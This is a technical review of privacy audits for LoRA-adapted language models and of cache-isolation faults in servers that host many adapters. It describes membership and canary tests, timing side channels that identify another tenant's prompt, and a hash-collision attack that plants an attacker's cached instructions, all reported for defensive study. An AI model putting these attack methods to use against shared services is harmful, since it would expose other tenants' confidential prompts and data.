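Allowing for sampling error lowers the bound. With 100 canaries in each group, these rates mean 20 detections and one false alarm, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be 5%. At 95% confidence, the result supports only ε ≥ 0.8. With 1,000 canaries in each group the bound is about 2.3, and with 10,000 it is about 2.8. These figures assume that each canary is an independent trial, which is optimistic when all of them go into the same training run.

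A test can also reveal leakage if the canaries it doesn't flag are almost always absent from the training data. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the larger of two bounds, ln(TPR/FPR) and ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)). Suppose a test flags 99.9% of planted canaries but also half of those that were not planted. The first formula gives only 0.7, but the second gives 6.2 because a canary that the test doesn't flag is almost certainly absent. *ContextLeak* planted its canaries in the examples supplied with a prompt, so its results don't concern adapters, but the arithmetic is the same. The method also works for ordinary records if the members and non-members come from the same source, as in the Penn Treebank test that implied an ε of at least about 4.

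An audit cannot prove that a privacy guarantee holds, though it can refute one, because it tries only a few attacks on a few canaries in one dataset. In the benchmark by Marek and colleagues, three attacks on the same LoRA adapters, trained without DP on far data, had AUCs of 0.56, 0.66 and 0.93. An auditor who ran only the first attack would have reported very little leakage.

### Auditing in one training run

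The traditional audit plants a single canary, or leaves it out, and repeats the whole training run hundreds or thousands of times to see how often an attacker can tell the difference. That is far too expensive for most language models. In 2023 Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single run. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, set out the procedure:

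1. Prepare a set of canaries and toss a coin for each, adding it to the training data on heads.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for example by how low the model's loss on it is.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about those in between.
5. Compare the guesses with the coin tosses and work out the smallest ε that could explain so many correct answers.

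If δ is negligible, a guarantee of ε means that a guess about a fair coin can be right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who got 90 out of 100 guesses right could therefore reject ε = 1 and, at 95% confidence, put a lower bound of about 1.6 on ε.

Using a single training run saves compute, but the number of guesses then limits how large a leak the audit can demonstrate. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 support only ε ≥ 3.5, since a training run with that guarantee could still produce a perfect score about one time in twenty. With 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound rises to 5.8. A small one-run audit therefore can't show how severe a very large leak is, however good the attack.

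The canaries also interfere with one another. Suppose an auditor writes a dozen fake patient notes from the same template and plants only some of them in the training data. Training on those notes also lowers the model's loss on the ones left out, so the two groups' scores move closer together. The auditor then makes more mistakes and the lower bound on ε falls, even though the model has retained just as much. This cannot happen in the traditional audit, which uses only one canary at a time.

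Dagréou and colleagues designed a method called IBIS to reduce interference between canaries. It first estimates how much removing each training record would change the model's scores on that record and on others. It picks records with a large effect on themselves and a small effect on the canaries already chosen. It then alters the chosen records step by step to make them easier to detect and to bring their internal representations in the model closer to right angles with each other. The reason for using right angles is clearest in linear regression, where one canary's effect on another's loss is proportional to a kind of dot product between the two, so there is no interference when that product is zero.

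IBIS gave higher estimates of leakage than earlier ways of designing canaries for one-run audits, and it reduced the computation needed to design them by a factor of up to 100. However, the experiments used small image classifiers and did not test the method on a LoRA adapter. Text is also harder to adjust in tiny steps than image pixels.

### Which canaries work best for LoRA

A canary should be unusual enough for the model to retain it as a distinct record, but close enough to normal text for a small adapter to learn it. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) compared six canary designs at Google. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 LoRA for one epoch on about 466,000 Enron emails. For each design, they made 6,000 canaries, planted half in the training data and held back the rest. All the tests used the first 60 tokens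 of each canary.

| Design | How the canary is made |
|---|---|
| Random | 60 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 260,000 |
| Rare pair | Two tokens that each occur once in the data and never side by side, repeated 30 times |
| Real text | The opening of an email that was kept out of the training data |
| Half real | 30 tokens from a real email, continued for 30 more by a language model |
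| Template | A sentence filled in with an invented name, age, address, job and phone number |
| High temperature | An email written by the base model with its sampling temperature turned up |

The rare pair follows a 2025 proposal by Panda and colleagues. The high-temperature design is new. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words. At 0.8 the text is fairly normal, and at 3 it looks much like random tokens. Each token still depends on the ones before it, though, which seems to make the text easier for the same model to learn.

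Mitchell and colleagues ran two tests. The membership test compared each canary's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the base model. In the reconstruction test, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and asked for the last 10, accepting answers with up to five errors. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the number of held-back canaries that the model completed equally well.

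High-temperature canaries did best in both tests, but at different temperatures. In the membership test, canaries generated at the highest temperatures were the easiest to detect. In the reconstruction test, canaries generated at moderate temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 beat every older design, because the model has to generate the ending itself and very random text is hard to generate. Purely random canaries were comparatively weak in the membership test unless each appeared 30 times, so an auditor who used only random strings, the most obvious choice, could underestimate what a LoRA adapter retains.

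The best canary also depends on the adapter. In further experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, the best-memorized canaries were more random at higher LoRA ranks. Canaries chosen to suit a rank-64 adapter may therefore understate leakage from a rank-8 one. The choice also matters under DP, where in some training runs high-temperature canaries still leaked but none of the older designs gave a significant result.

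The designs also differ in whether the auditor needs to see private data. Half-real canaries contain pieces of real emails, so the auditor needs those emails to make them. High-temperature canaries need only a prompt that describes the general format, which suits an outside auditor who should not read a tenant's files. Template canaries give results that a tenant can easily understand, because the leaked item looks like a person's contact details.

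Most of the main results come from canaries that each appeared ten times and together replaced 6.4% of the training emails. Repetition makes leaks easier to measure, but the results apply to a record with ten copies. Under basic group privacy with negligible δ, a lower bound of 3 on ε for ten copies implies only ε ≥ 0.3 for a single record.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether a tenant could prevent leaks by keeping the adapter private and releasing only text generated with it. They produced 100,000 synthetic emails with the fine-tuned model, trained a fresh copy of Gemma on them, and looked for the original canaries in the copy. The canaries were much harder to detect than in the adapter, but the attack still found many and reconstructed the endings of some. Thousands of generated emails can together carry traces of a record that none of them quotes.

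### LoRA with and without differential privacy

Besides planting canaries, Marek and colleagues ran membership tests on ordinary records to see how much protection DP gives in practice. They compared the four methods on six datasets. The near data came from the Pile, which was used to pretrain Pythia, and consisted of computer code, Enron emails and two sets of book extracts, one of which had been in the pretraining data. The far data consisted of German Wikipedia and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. They cut each dataset into chunks of 256 tokens, and the DP guarantee covered one chunk.

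For each dataset and privacy level, the researchers chose settings that gave the four methods similar validation losses, so that a method could not look safer just because it had learned less. Their strongest attack computes the ratio between the fine-tuned model's loss on a record and the loss of a reference, or "shadow", model on the same record, then checks how unusual that ratio is compared with the ratios for a pool of other texts. The shadow model is another copy of Pythia, trained in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. The table gives the mean AUC, where ε = ∞ means training without DP.

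| Method | Far, ε = ∞ | Far, ε = 8 | Far, ε = 0.1 | Near, ε = ∞ | Near, ε = 8 | Near, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Output layer only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Without DP, the attack separated members from non-members almost perfectly, even for LoRA, where every AUC was 1.00 except for 0.86 on SAMSum. LoRA-Leak and the other attacks on ordinary adapters had lower AUCs, but their attackers did not have a shadow model trained on data like the tenant's. With DP at ε = 8, LoRA was one of the two best-protected methods on both kinds of data.

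An outsider would find it hard to train such a shadow model, so the results with the public base model as the reference may be more realistic. With that reference, the mean AUC for LoRA without DP was 0.66 on far data and 0.94 on near data. At ε = 8, these values fell to 0.51 and 0.52, hardly better than guessing. A moderate privacy guarantee may therefore stop an attacker who has only the public model, but leave some risk from one who has similar records.

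Marek and colleagues conclude that data closer to the pretraining data leaks more at the same ε, even if the base model never saw it. LoRA's results on Pythia 1B fit this at ε = 8 and without DP, but not at ε = 0.1. Results on other models are also mixed. On two OLMo models, LoRA adapters at ε = 8 had higher AUCs on data far from the pretraining data (0.94 and 0.98) than on data close to it (0.80 and 0.85). A tenant's unusual data is therefore not necessarily safe just because the base model has seen nothing like it.

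Comparisons between privacy levels can also mislead, because the researchers could not always match the losses across them. On SAMSum, a LoRA adapter for the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B had an AUC of 0.53 without DP and 0.79 at ε = 8. The AUC was lower without DP because that adapter had learned less (its validation loss was 2.68, against 2.36 with DP), not because DP caused the leak.

### Scores above the theoretical limit

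Several of the results at ε = 0.1 are higher than DP allows. With a negligible δ, the largest AUC that any membership attack can reach is

1/2 + (e^ε − 1) / (2(e^ε + 1))

The highest AUC that differential privacy allows is almost 1 at ε = 8, so the results at that level are unremarkable. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.525, but 19 of the 24 AUCs that Marek and colleagues report for Pythia 1B at that level are 0.55 or higher, including 0.66 for LoRA on German Wikipedia and 0.80 for full fine-tuning on computer code. An AUC of 0.80 would require an ε of at least 1.4.

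The paper does not explain this. Its other figures suggest that the attack was detecting something besides leakage from the fine-tuned model, so the scores do not necessarily mean that the DP training was faulty. The AUC for full fine-tuning on code was slightly higher at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8, although training at ε = 0.1 used far more noise. The ε = 0.1 model had also learned nothing useful, since its validation loss of 1.577 was worse than the untouched base model's 1.539. When the attack used the public base model as the reference, the AUC for the same model fell to 0.52.

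The shadow model is a possible cause. If it was trained on the records that served as non-members in the test, it would have a lower loss on them. The ratio between the two models' losses would then separate members from non-members even if the fine-tuned model had retained nothing. The paper says only that the shadow model trained on "a different split" of the data, so it may have included those records. If the shadow model had the same DP guarantee as the target, this effect could raise the limit only to about 0.55, and most of the scores would still be too high. If it trained without DP, this limit would not apply. Running the attack on the untouched base model would test this explanation, because any AUC clearly above 0.5 would have to come from the shadow model or from a difference between the two groups of records.

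The canary results are similarly puzzling. With full fine-tuning on near data, the average exposure of random canaries rose from 1.56 at ε = 8 to 3.74 at ε = 0.1, although the stronger privacy at ε = 0.1 should have lowered it. With LoRA, the average was 1.54 at both levels.

Until someone explains these scores, they are poor evidence that DP fails in practice at ε = 0.1, or that one method leaks more than another at that level. The same effect could have inflated the shadow-model results at ε = 8. The results with the public base model avoid this problem, but they come from a weaker attack and may understate the risk.

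Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for effective protection, but in their experiments that made the adapters useless. On SAMSum, the base model had a validation loss of 2.747. LoRA lowered it to 2.313 without DP. With DP at ε = 8, the loss was 2.462, which kept about two thirds of the improvement. At ε = 0.1 it was 2.761, slightly worse than with no adapter. On German Wikipedia, even ε = 8 eliminated the benefit. Larger datasets would allow a better trade-off because each record has less influence. A tenant with a few thousand documents, however, may have to choose between a strong guarantee and a useful adapter.

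### Testing a provider from outside

A tenant may also want to know whether its documents have been used to train a shared model. Many providers promise business customers that they don't do this by default, but customers have no direct way to check. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a test that an ordinary account holder could run.

The researchers consider reinforcement learning, in which a provider improves a model by rewarding answers that users rate highly. This training changes how a model behaves more than which facts it stores, so planted text is a poor way to detect it. When the researchers put random strings in documents and later looked for them, they could barely distinguish models trained on the documents from models that were not (AUC 0.54).

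With a behavioural canary, the auditor plants a habit instead of a secret. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and gives good ratings to answers that include an odd stylistic feature, such as a particular sequence of emojis or a signature in capital letters. If the provider trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to use that feature when the marker appears. The auditor later uses new documents to measure how much the marker raises the probability of the feature.

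Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models on a question-answering task, half of them with the documents and half without. Canaries made up 1% of the training examples. The test detected 67% of the models trained on the documents and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the others, with an AUC of 0.756. The 90% interval for the detection rate is wide, from 33% to 77%. On a second task, on meeting summaries, the detection rate was 60% and the AUC was 0.762. The canaries did not noticeably affect the quality of the models' answers.

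A false-accusation rate of 10% is too high for the test to settle a dispute on its own. If one provider in ten broke its promise, only about 43% of the providers that failed the test would be guilty. The test also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which not every service returns.

The 1% share is a bigger obstacle for a tenant. Published reinforcement-learning datasets have contained roughly 31,000 to 144,000 examples, so an auditor would need about 300 to 1,400 canaries to survive the provider's filtering. One customer among thousands might supply far less than 1% of the data, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. A negative result would then be weak evidence that the provider had kept its promise. The test also detects only training on documents, so a provider that left them out but trained on the customer's questions, answers and ratings would count as compliant.

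### Looking for one tenant's canary through another's adapter

None of these audits plants a secret in the training data of one tenant's adapter and looks for it through another tenant's adapter. Marek and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues query the model that trained on the canaries, or a model trained on its output. Chen and colleagues come closest to this setting. They test whether one customer's data has changed a shared model, but their experiments don't include adapters belonging to different customers.

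The result of such an audit should be easy to interpret, because the values expected under non-interference are known in advance. If tenant B's answers do not depend on tenant A's data, A's canaries should have an average exposure of about 1.44 bits through B's adapter, and a membership test should have an AUC of 0.5. Auditors do not have to decide how much memorization is acceptable, as they do with a tenant's own adapter. A random 10-digit number that exists only in A's training data would be very unlikely to appear in B's answers by chance, since a single guess has one chance in ten billion of being right.

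A positive result would not show whether the cause was access to A's adapter, mixed state or shared training. A negative result would be most informative about shared training, because its effects are in the weights for every request. Mixed state may occur only under heavy load or after a particular sequence of requests, so a few thousand canary queries on a quiet server could easily miss it. Finding those faults requires tests of the serving software, such as a differential checker for cache keys.

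## Laboratory tests of software that serves many adapters

Researchers test directly for mixed state by sending the same prompt under two adapters, or with two cache salts, and checking which stored data the second request reads. The main study of this kind found that software that separates adapters correctly inside each server can fail to do so once several servers share a cache. Some requests then got wrong answers, and an outsider could identify another tenant's prompt from the timing of replies. The study did not recover any fine-tuning data.

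### How a shared cache tier mixes up adapters

A server that finds no match in its own prefix cache can look in the shared cache tier. It does this through a connector, a piece of software that builds a second lookup key of its own. Song and colleagues traced the fault to this second key. It goes wrong in four steps:

1. One server handles a prompt under adapter A and computes the KV cache.
2. Its connector saves that KV cache in the shared tier, under a key computed from the prompt's tokens and a few facts about the base model.
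3. Another server receives the same prompt under adapter B. It has no local match, so its connector computes a key for the shared tier.
4. The two keys are identical. The second server loads A's KV cache and writes an answer with B's weights.

The adapter's identity never passes between the server's own cache and the shared tier, though neither is broken on its own.

Song and colleagues read the source code of three connectors for vLLM, each developed by an independent team: LMCache, the Mooncake integration, and vLLM's built-in connector for storing caches as files. When a server computes a KV cache, it has the adapter's identity, the salt, and the version and numerical precision of the weights, but none of the three connectors receives any of these. They get the tokens, the model's name, the number format of the cache, and some details of how the model is split across GPUs.

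Some people already knew about parts of the problem. One deployment guide tells operators to switch to a new storage area whenever they change the weights or adapters, and the LMCache project had closed a request for adapter-aware keys as "not planned".

### What happened when the servers ran

A gap in source code may never matter in practice, so Song and colleagues also ran the software. They tested vLLM with LMCache and with the file-based connector, and SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, with its own shared cache. The tests covered 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The Mooncake finding is based only on the source code.

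In each test, one server filled the shared tier, then a second server with a different configuration processed the same tokens. An internal counter showed how many tokens the second server had loaded KV cache for instead of computing it. The researchers compared the second server's answers with those the same configuration gave when the shared tier was switched off. Each stage ran in a fresh process, so anything that carried over must have come from the shared tier.

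The first test paired an adapter trained to answer in English with one trained to answer in French. All 30 prompts loaded the other adapter's KV cache, and 25 of the answers differed from what the requested adapter wrote on its own.

To test whether the answers were also worse, the researchers trained two adapters to label reviews as positive or negative, one in the normal way and one with the labels reversed. They scored each adapter against its own labelling rule. On 100 short reviews, the reversed adapter was right 94% of the time by itself and 64% of the time when it read the normal adapter's KV cache. The fault turned 32 right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones.

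With only two labels, a wrong answer is the one the other tenant's adapter would normally give. On 200 longer film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 71.5%.

Adapters are only one of the settings that the shared key can omit. The effects of the others varied widely.

| Setting that differed between the servers | Effect of reading the other server's KV cache |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Accuracy on short reviews fell from 94% to 64% |
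| Version of the model's weights | Accuracy on reviews fell from 89.3% to 75.0% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model; the drop from 95.7% to 94.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model could be chance |
| Precision of the weights | 34 of 40 answers changed, but accuracy showed no significant loss |
| Number format of the KV cache (SGLang only) | Accuracy on reasoning questions fell to zero |
| Cache salt | The computed state is the same, but timing reveals that somebody else sent the prompt |

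The reversed labels make the adapter result close to a worst case, because the two adapters disagreed about every review. When models agree, sharing a cache may not visibly reduce accuracy. An instruction-tuned model loaded its base model's cache on 18 of 20 prompts and still scored 94%. On a set of school mathematics problems, two versions of a model shared a cache 96% of the time, and the fall in accuracy from 76% to 71% was not statistically significant. In that test, only a short question of about 70 tokens was cached, and the model computed the reasoning afresh.

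Even a small amount of another adapter's cache can reduce accuracy. Song and colleagues varied how much of the prompt's cache came from another adapter and recomputed the rest. Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when the cache for the first quarter of the prompt (33 tokens) came from the wrong adapter. Using that adapter's cache for the whole prompt lowered accuracy no further. The start of a prompt seems to determine how the model processes the rest, so recomputing most of the cache would not be a reliable fix.

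### How often it would happen

The fault can occur only when tenants send prompts that open with the same tokens and the shared opening fills at least one of the fixed-size chunks in which the connector stores KV caches. In the vLLM tests, a chunk was 128 tokens. Two customers whose prompts begin with the same long template instructions would collide, but two law firms whose prompts begin with their own client files would not.

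Song and colleagues had no records from a real service showing how common this is, so they constructed workloads. The workloads mixed servers running the same model at two weight precisions, not servers with different adapters. Both groups of servers shared eight long system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a user's question), and each request added a real user's question.

In the worst case, one group filled the shared tier with every prompt before the other group sent anything. The second group then read the first group's cache on 167 of 200 requests (83.5%). In the best case, each group's server was already running with the common prompts in its own cache, and 3 of 200 requests (1.5%) went wrong.

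A test with four live servers, 600 requests and 32 system prompts gave figures between these limits. About 10% of requests read the wrong cache when the router spread them evenly over the servers. Almost none did when the router kept sending the same kind of request to the same server. In a related set of runs with evenly spread requests, the rate rose from 3% with 8 system prompts to 16% with 128, because each server's own cache overflowed and the server had to check the shared tier more often.

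A newly started server is the most exposed because its own cache is empty. In one test of a model update, a new server read the old version's state on all 100 of its requests, and its accuracy was 73% instead of 92%. Operators often start servers to handle extra traffic, so a fault that looks rare in steady running may be concentrated in the periods when new servers start.

The rates for adapters could well be higher. A server's weight precision stays fixed while it runs, but one server may handle hundreds of adapters, and each needs its own copy of a common prompt in the local cache. That leaves more local cache misses for the shared tier to serve. Nobody has published measurements of these rates.

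### Identifying a prompt despite the salt

Omitting the salt threatens privacy more directly. In this test, a victim set a salt so that nobody else could reuse its cached prompts. An attacker who did not know the salt sent requests to a different server that used the same shared tier. The attacker tried each prompt from a list the victim might have sent and measured the time to the first token of the reply. A fast first token suggested that the shared tier already held that prompt.

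The attacker picked the right prompt every time from lists of up to ten candidates, and 93% of the time from a list of 100, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. The salt worked as documented when the shared tier was switched off. Unlike earlier attacks of this type, this one did not require the attacker's requests to go to the same server as the victim's.

The attack only chooses from a list, so it cannot reveal a prompt the attacker never thought of. Heavy load on the shared tier hid the attack's signal, and a faster connection to the tier made the signal clearer.

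These results involve two kinds of harm. When tenant B gets an answer shaped by A's adapter, the main harm is that the answer may be wrong. B also learns a little about how A's adapter behaves, but only if B notices something odd. The timing attack reveals something A sent, although A's answers remain correct. An operator would miss the timing leak by checking only the quality of answers, and might overlook wrong answers by checking only for disclosure.

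Neither test shows that A's training text can reach B. The second server generates every token with B's weights, and B supplied the prompt. A's KV cache for a half-finished record could conceivably carry some of what A's adapter had memorized about the rest, because A's weights helped produce the cached values. The experiments did not test for this, and their labelling tasks contained no secrets to recover.

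### Adding the missing settings to the key

The obvious repair is to include the adapter's identity and the salt in the shared key. Song and colleagues did this for vLLM and SGLang, and also added the weight version, weight precision and cache format. Two practical problems complicate this repair.

Servers often number their adapters in the order they load them, so the same adapter may be number 1 on one server and number 3 on another. If the cache key contained that number, the two servers could not share that adapter's caches. Worse, two different adapters could each be number 1 on separate servers. The key therefore needs to identify each adapter in the same way on every server.

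Different parts of the software read and write the cache. In vLLM, the scheduler looks up a prompt before the model runs, and a worker process saves the result afterwards. The scheduler has the adapter's name and the salt, but the worker may not. If only the scheduler used the new key, it would not find entries that the worker had saved under the old one. No data would leak, but the shared tier would stop being useful without producing an error.

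The researchers tested the two request-level settings separately. The table gives the number of tokens the second server loaded from the shared tier in each case.

| Added to the key | Same adapter and salt | Different adapter | Different salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 656 | 640 | 672 |
| Adapter only | 656 | 0 | 672 |
| Salt only | 656 | 640 | 0 |
| Both | 656 | 0 | 0 |

A partial repair can therefore look complete to someone who tests only one setting. Including both in the key stopped improper sharing without blocking legitimate sharing.

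The repair made no measurable difference to the speed of a cache hit, but it increased storage use because entries that used to overwrite or stand in for one another are now separate. The same twelve prompts took 214 MB for one configuration and 856 MB for four. If the storage budget stays fixed, the cache evicts useful entries. In one overloaded test, the wait for the first token rose from 0.024 to 0.065 seconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. Operators with many adapters therefore have a financial reason to leave the keys as they are.

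The vLLM version of the repair identifies an adapter by its name. That is enough if no two tenants can use the same name and nobody replaces an adapter's weights without renaming it. The SGLang version is stricter and computes a fingerprint from the adapter's contents. The first computation took about a second for a 40 MB adapter.

### The differential checker

Repairing known gaps doesn't show whether others remain, so Song and colleagues also built a differential checker. It keeps the prompt fixed, changes one setting, and compares both the KV cache and the key. It reports a fault if

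KV(x, c) ≠ KV(x, c′) and Key(x, c) = Key(x, c′)

where x is the prompt and c and c′ are two configurations that differ only in that setting. In other words, the stored data changed but the label on it did not. The salt needs a slightly different rule because it never changes the stored data. For the salt, the checker reports a fault if two requests that must not share have the same key.

One form of the checker runs a small model on an ordinary processor at full precision, where two identical runs give exactly the same numbers. Any difference in the KV cache must come from the changed setting, not from rounding. The researchers tested five settings, one of which they had deliberately left out of the repaired key. The checker reported all five with the original key and only the omitted one with the repaired key.

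Another form of test examines what real servers write to the shared tier. When Song and colleagues removed the adapter's identity from the repaired key, 42 of 43 stored pages had the same name but different contents. When they restored it, none did. This test is much more sensitive than reading the answers. In the experiments on weight precision, accuracy hardly changed even though the servers were using each other's caches on most requests.

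The checker examines only the settings on its list. If a future version of vLLM adds a feature that alters the KV cache, the checker will not find the omission until a developer adds that feature to the list.

It is also not designed to find weaknesses in the hash, the function that turns all these settings into a short key. A good hash makes it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same key. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Cache Me, Catch You* that vLLM and several other frameworks had used fast hashes without this property. In their experiments, an attacker could craft a prompt with the same key as a different prompt, so that other users' requests loaded the attacker's cached instructions. The search took about half an hour on two processor cores. vLLM's developers have since fixed the flaw. Checking one ordinary prompt under two adapters would not have revealed it,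 because the two keys would have differed, as they should.

### Different releases of the same engine

Song and colleagues got different results from two releases of SGLang. In the older one, 0.5.8.post1, a tenant could reuse 1,024 tokens from another tenant's cached prompt even though their salts differed. In 0.5.20, the salt kept tenants apart both inside the server and in the shared tier.

Release 0.5.20 also adds an adapter identifier to the shared key. Two adapters with opposite labelling rules stayed separate over 200 reviews, and accuracy was 92.0% with or without the shared tier. The older release could not complete the equivalent test, so it is unknown whether that release separates adapters.

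The new identifier comes from the adapter's name and file path, which creates a subtler fault. When the researchers replaced an adapter's weights but kept the same name and path, the new adapter read the old one's KV cache for the whole 5,376-token prompt. A tenant that retrains its own adapter every month would therefore get stale answers. Data would leak between tenants only if an operator gave one tenant a name and path that had belonged to another.

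SGLang's identifier can also separate caches unnecessarily. Identical adapters at two paths could not share a cache, and neither could copies that two servers had loaded while running. This wastes computation but does not harm privacy.

A clean result therefore applies only to the release, connector and options tested. The vLLM tests used release 0.9.2, but some systems in Kliukovkin's survey of November 2026 were already using release 0.30, which may not have the same faults or safeguards.

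### Timing leaks inside one server

Prefix caches can leak through timing even without a shared tier. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how prompts leak when tenants share KV caches. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites their work among studies in which repeated probing could recover part or all of another user's input. Because the cache matches prompts from the beginning, an attacker who has guessed one piece correctly can go on to guess the next.

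vLLM's developers have acknowledged the problem as CVE-2025-46570. The advisory, which appears in a public database of software flaws as OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* (2025), reports a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Timing distinguished a cache hit from a miss with an AUC of 0.571 when the matching prefix was one token long and 0.99 when it was eight. The first figure is only slightly better than guessing, and the second is nearly perfect.

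The test used unusually small cache blocks of two tokens. With blocks of 16, the size in some other vLLM experiments, an attacker would have to guess 16 tokens correctly before seeing any signal. Guessing that many is much harder for free text, but may be feasible for a standard form in which only a name is unknown. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity and lists release 0.9.0 as the fix. That release added the cache salt, which is off by default, so upgrading alone does not close the leak.

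Tenants with different LoRA adapters are partly protected when a server includes the adapter's identity in its local cache key. They never share blocks in that cache, so they can't use it to detect each other's prompts. The leak affects tenants who use the base model directly, tenants who use the same adapter, and tenants whose servers share a cache tier that doesn't distinguish between adapters.

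*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured when the signal is strong enough to use by comparing the times of cache hits and misses across several models, prompt lengths and request rates, and on two types of GPU. Long prefixes and large models made the difference clearer because a hit saved more computation. The difference was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. A faster GPU narrowed it by speeding up the misses. A busy server hid it because every request spent most of its time waiting in a queue.

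Testing only at peak hours could mislead an operator, because the leak is hardest to see then and an attacker can choose a quiet time of night. Song and colleagues saw the same dependence on load in the shared tier.

The surest defence is to give every tenant a separate cache, but this loses the savings from reusing prompts that many tenants share. CacheSolidarity tries to keep most of those savings. It labels each cache entry with the user who created it. When a second user reuses an entry, the system flags it, and from then on other users cannot reuse what follows that entry unless they created the next part themselves. Many customers can therefore share a standard opening, but someone who tries one name after another soon learns nothing more. The system can also switch this restriction off when hits and misses are too close in timing to reveal anything useful.

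In tests, it allowed up to 70% more cache reuse than separate caches and reduced waiting times by up to 30%. Pennas and colleagues note that it cannot protect a secret in the very first cache entry, because there is no earlier entry to flag, and that it cannot stop an attacker whose first guess is right. In four collections of real prompts, it protected about 96%. The simulated attacker guessed with BERT, a small language model from 2018, so a modern model might guess right the first time more often. The researchers recommend full separation where a service needs complete protection.

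CacheSolidarity works inside one vLLM server. Its labels would not help if a connector saved the same entries in a shared tier without them.

### Adapters that share a cache on purpose

Developers have designed some adapters to share a KV cache, so sharing between adapters is not always a fault. Some applications send one long document through several adapters in turn, for example to write an answer and then check it, and recomputing the cache for each adapter is slow.

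*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) changes when an adapter takes effect. An ordinary LoRA adapter alters how the model processes every token. An activated one alters only how it processes a special sequence of tokens and whatever follows. Greenewald and colleagues prove that the keys and values before that sequence are the same as the base model's, so the base model and any number of activated adapters can share the cache for that part of the prompt. They cannot share the cache for the part after activation, including any text the adapter has written.

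In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built cross-model cache reuse into a version of vLLM. They removed the adapter's identity from the cache key for blocks before the activation point and kept it for later blocks. In their tests, the step that calls an adapter finished up to 58 times faster.

A test that requires a different key for every adapter would wrongly report this design as a fault. Song and colleagues' checker would not, because it reports a fault only when the same key covers different data. The test needs to check the block in which the adapter takes effect. Suppose blocks hold 16 tokens and the adapter takes effect at token 40. The first two blocks contain only state computed by the base model, but the third covers tokens 33 to 48 and includes some state computed with the adapter. If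 its key left out the adapter's identity, another tenant could load state that the adapter had altered.

Shared blocks also bring back the timing leak. With ordinary LoRA, the cache key includes the adapter's identity, which happens to hide tenants' prompts from each other. Activated LoRA removes that identity from the key for the part of the prompt most likely to contain a confidential document. One tenant's prompts can then affect another's reply times, though not its answers, so the salt is essential when the adapters belong to different tenants.

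Other designs accept an approximate result. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, let ordinary adapters continue from the base model's KV cache, although they had not been trained to. With an 8,000-token document already cached, the first token arrived in 30 milliseconds instead of 486. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8% with one adapter. With another, trained from a different random start, it fell by only 0.8 points, which could be chance.

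The differential checker would flag Rajput's method because the adapter would have computed different keys and values from those in the cache. But the cache comes from the frozen base model, so no tenant's data reaches another. A tester therefore has to check which weights produced the cached state as well as whether that state is exactly right.

*LRAgent* (2026) splits each KV cache into a large part from the base model, which adapters share, and a small part specific to each adapter. The name "base part" can be misleading in a model with many layers. Even if a layer multiplies its input by the base model's weights alone, earlier layers changed by an adapter may have already altered that input. Unless the base model alone computed the shared part from beginning to end, it may carry traces of the adapter that ran first. This matters little if one company owns all the adapters, which is the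 setting such designs are meant for, but it would matter if an operator used the same software for competing customers.

### Testing at realistic scale

Song and colleagues mostly compared two configurations at a time, on a single machine with a separate cache server. A commercial service may have a thousand adapters on many machines and constantly load, unload and evict them. Kliukovkin's survey of 62 multi-adapter systems shows that published research does little to close the gap between these tests and commercial services.

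Symbiosis is the only system in the survey with trust among its design goals. It protects the intermediate values that pass between machines when they split a model's work. None of the 62 systems deals with the admission of untrusted adapters or prevents one tenant's load from slowing another's requests. Most were built to make serving faster, and their tests measure speed.

The tests are also small. Of the 47 systems whose papers state the number of adapters in the main experiment, half used 20 or fewer, and only four used 1,000 or more. Many of the larger counts come from separate experiments with random weights or with many copies of a few trained adapters. Random weights can show that two adapters share a cache, but not how much this harms a real task. Copies of one adapter can hide the fault completely, because identical adapters produce identical caches.

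Testing every pair is feasible for 20 adapters, which form 190 pairs, but hardly for 1,000, which form 499,500. The differential checker avoids much of this work because a key that correctly includes the adapter's identity separates all pairs at once. But the checker tests only the rule for making keys, so it would miss a server that applies the wrong adapter to one row of a batch, or reuses a memory page too early, when hundreds of adapters share limited space.

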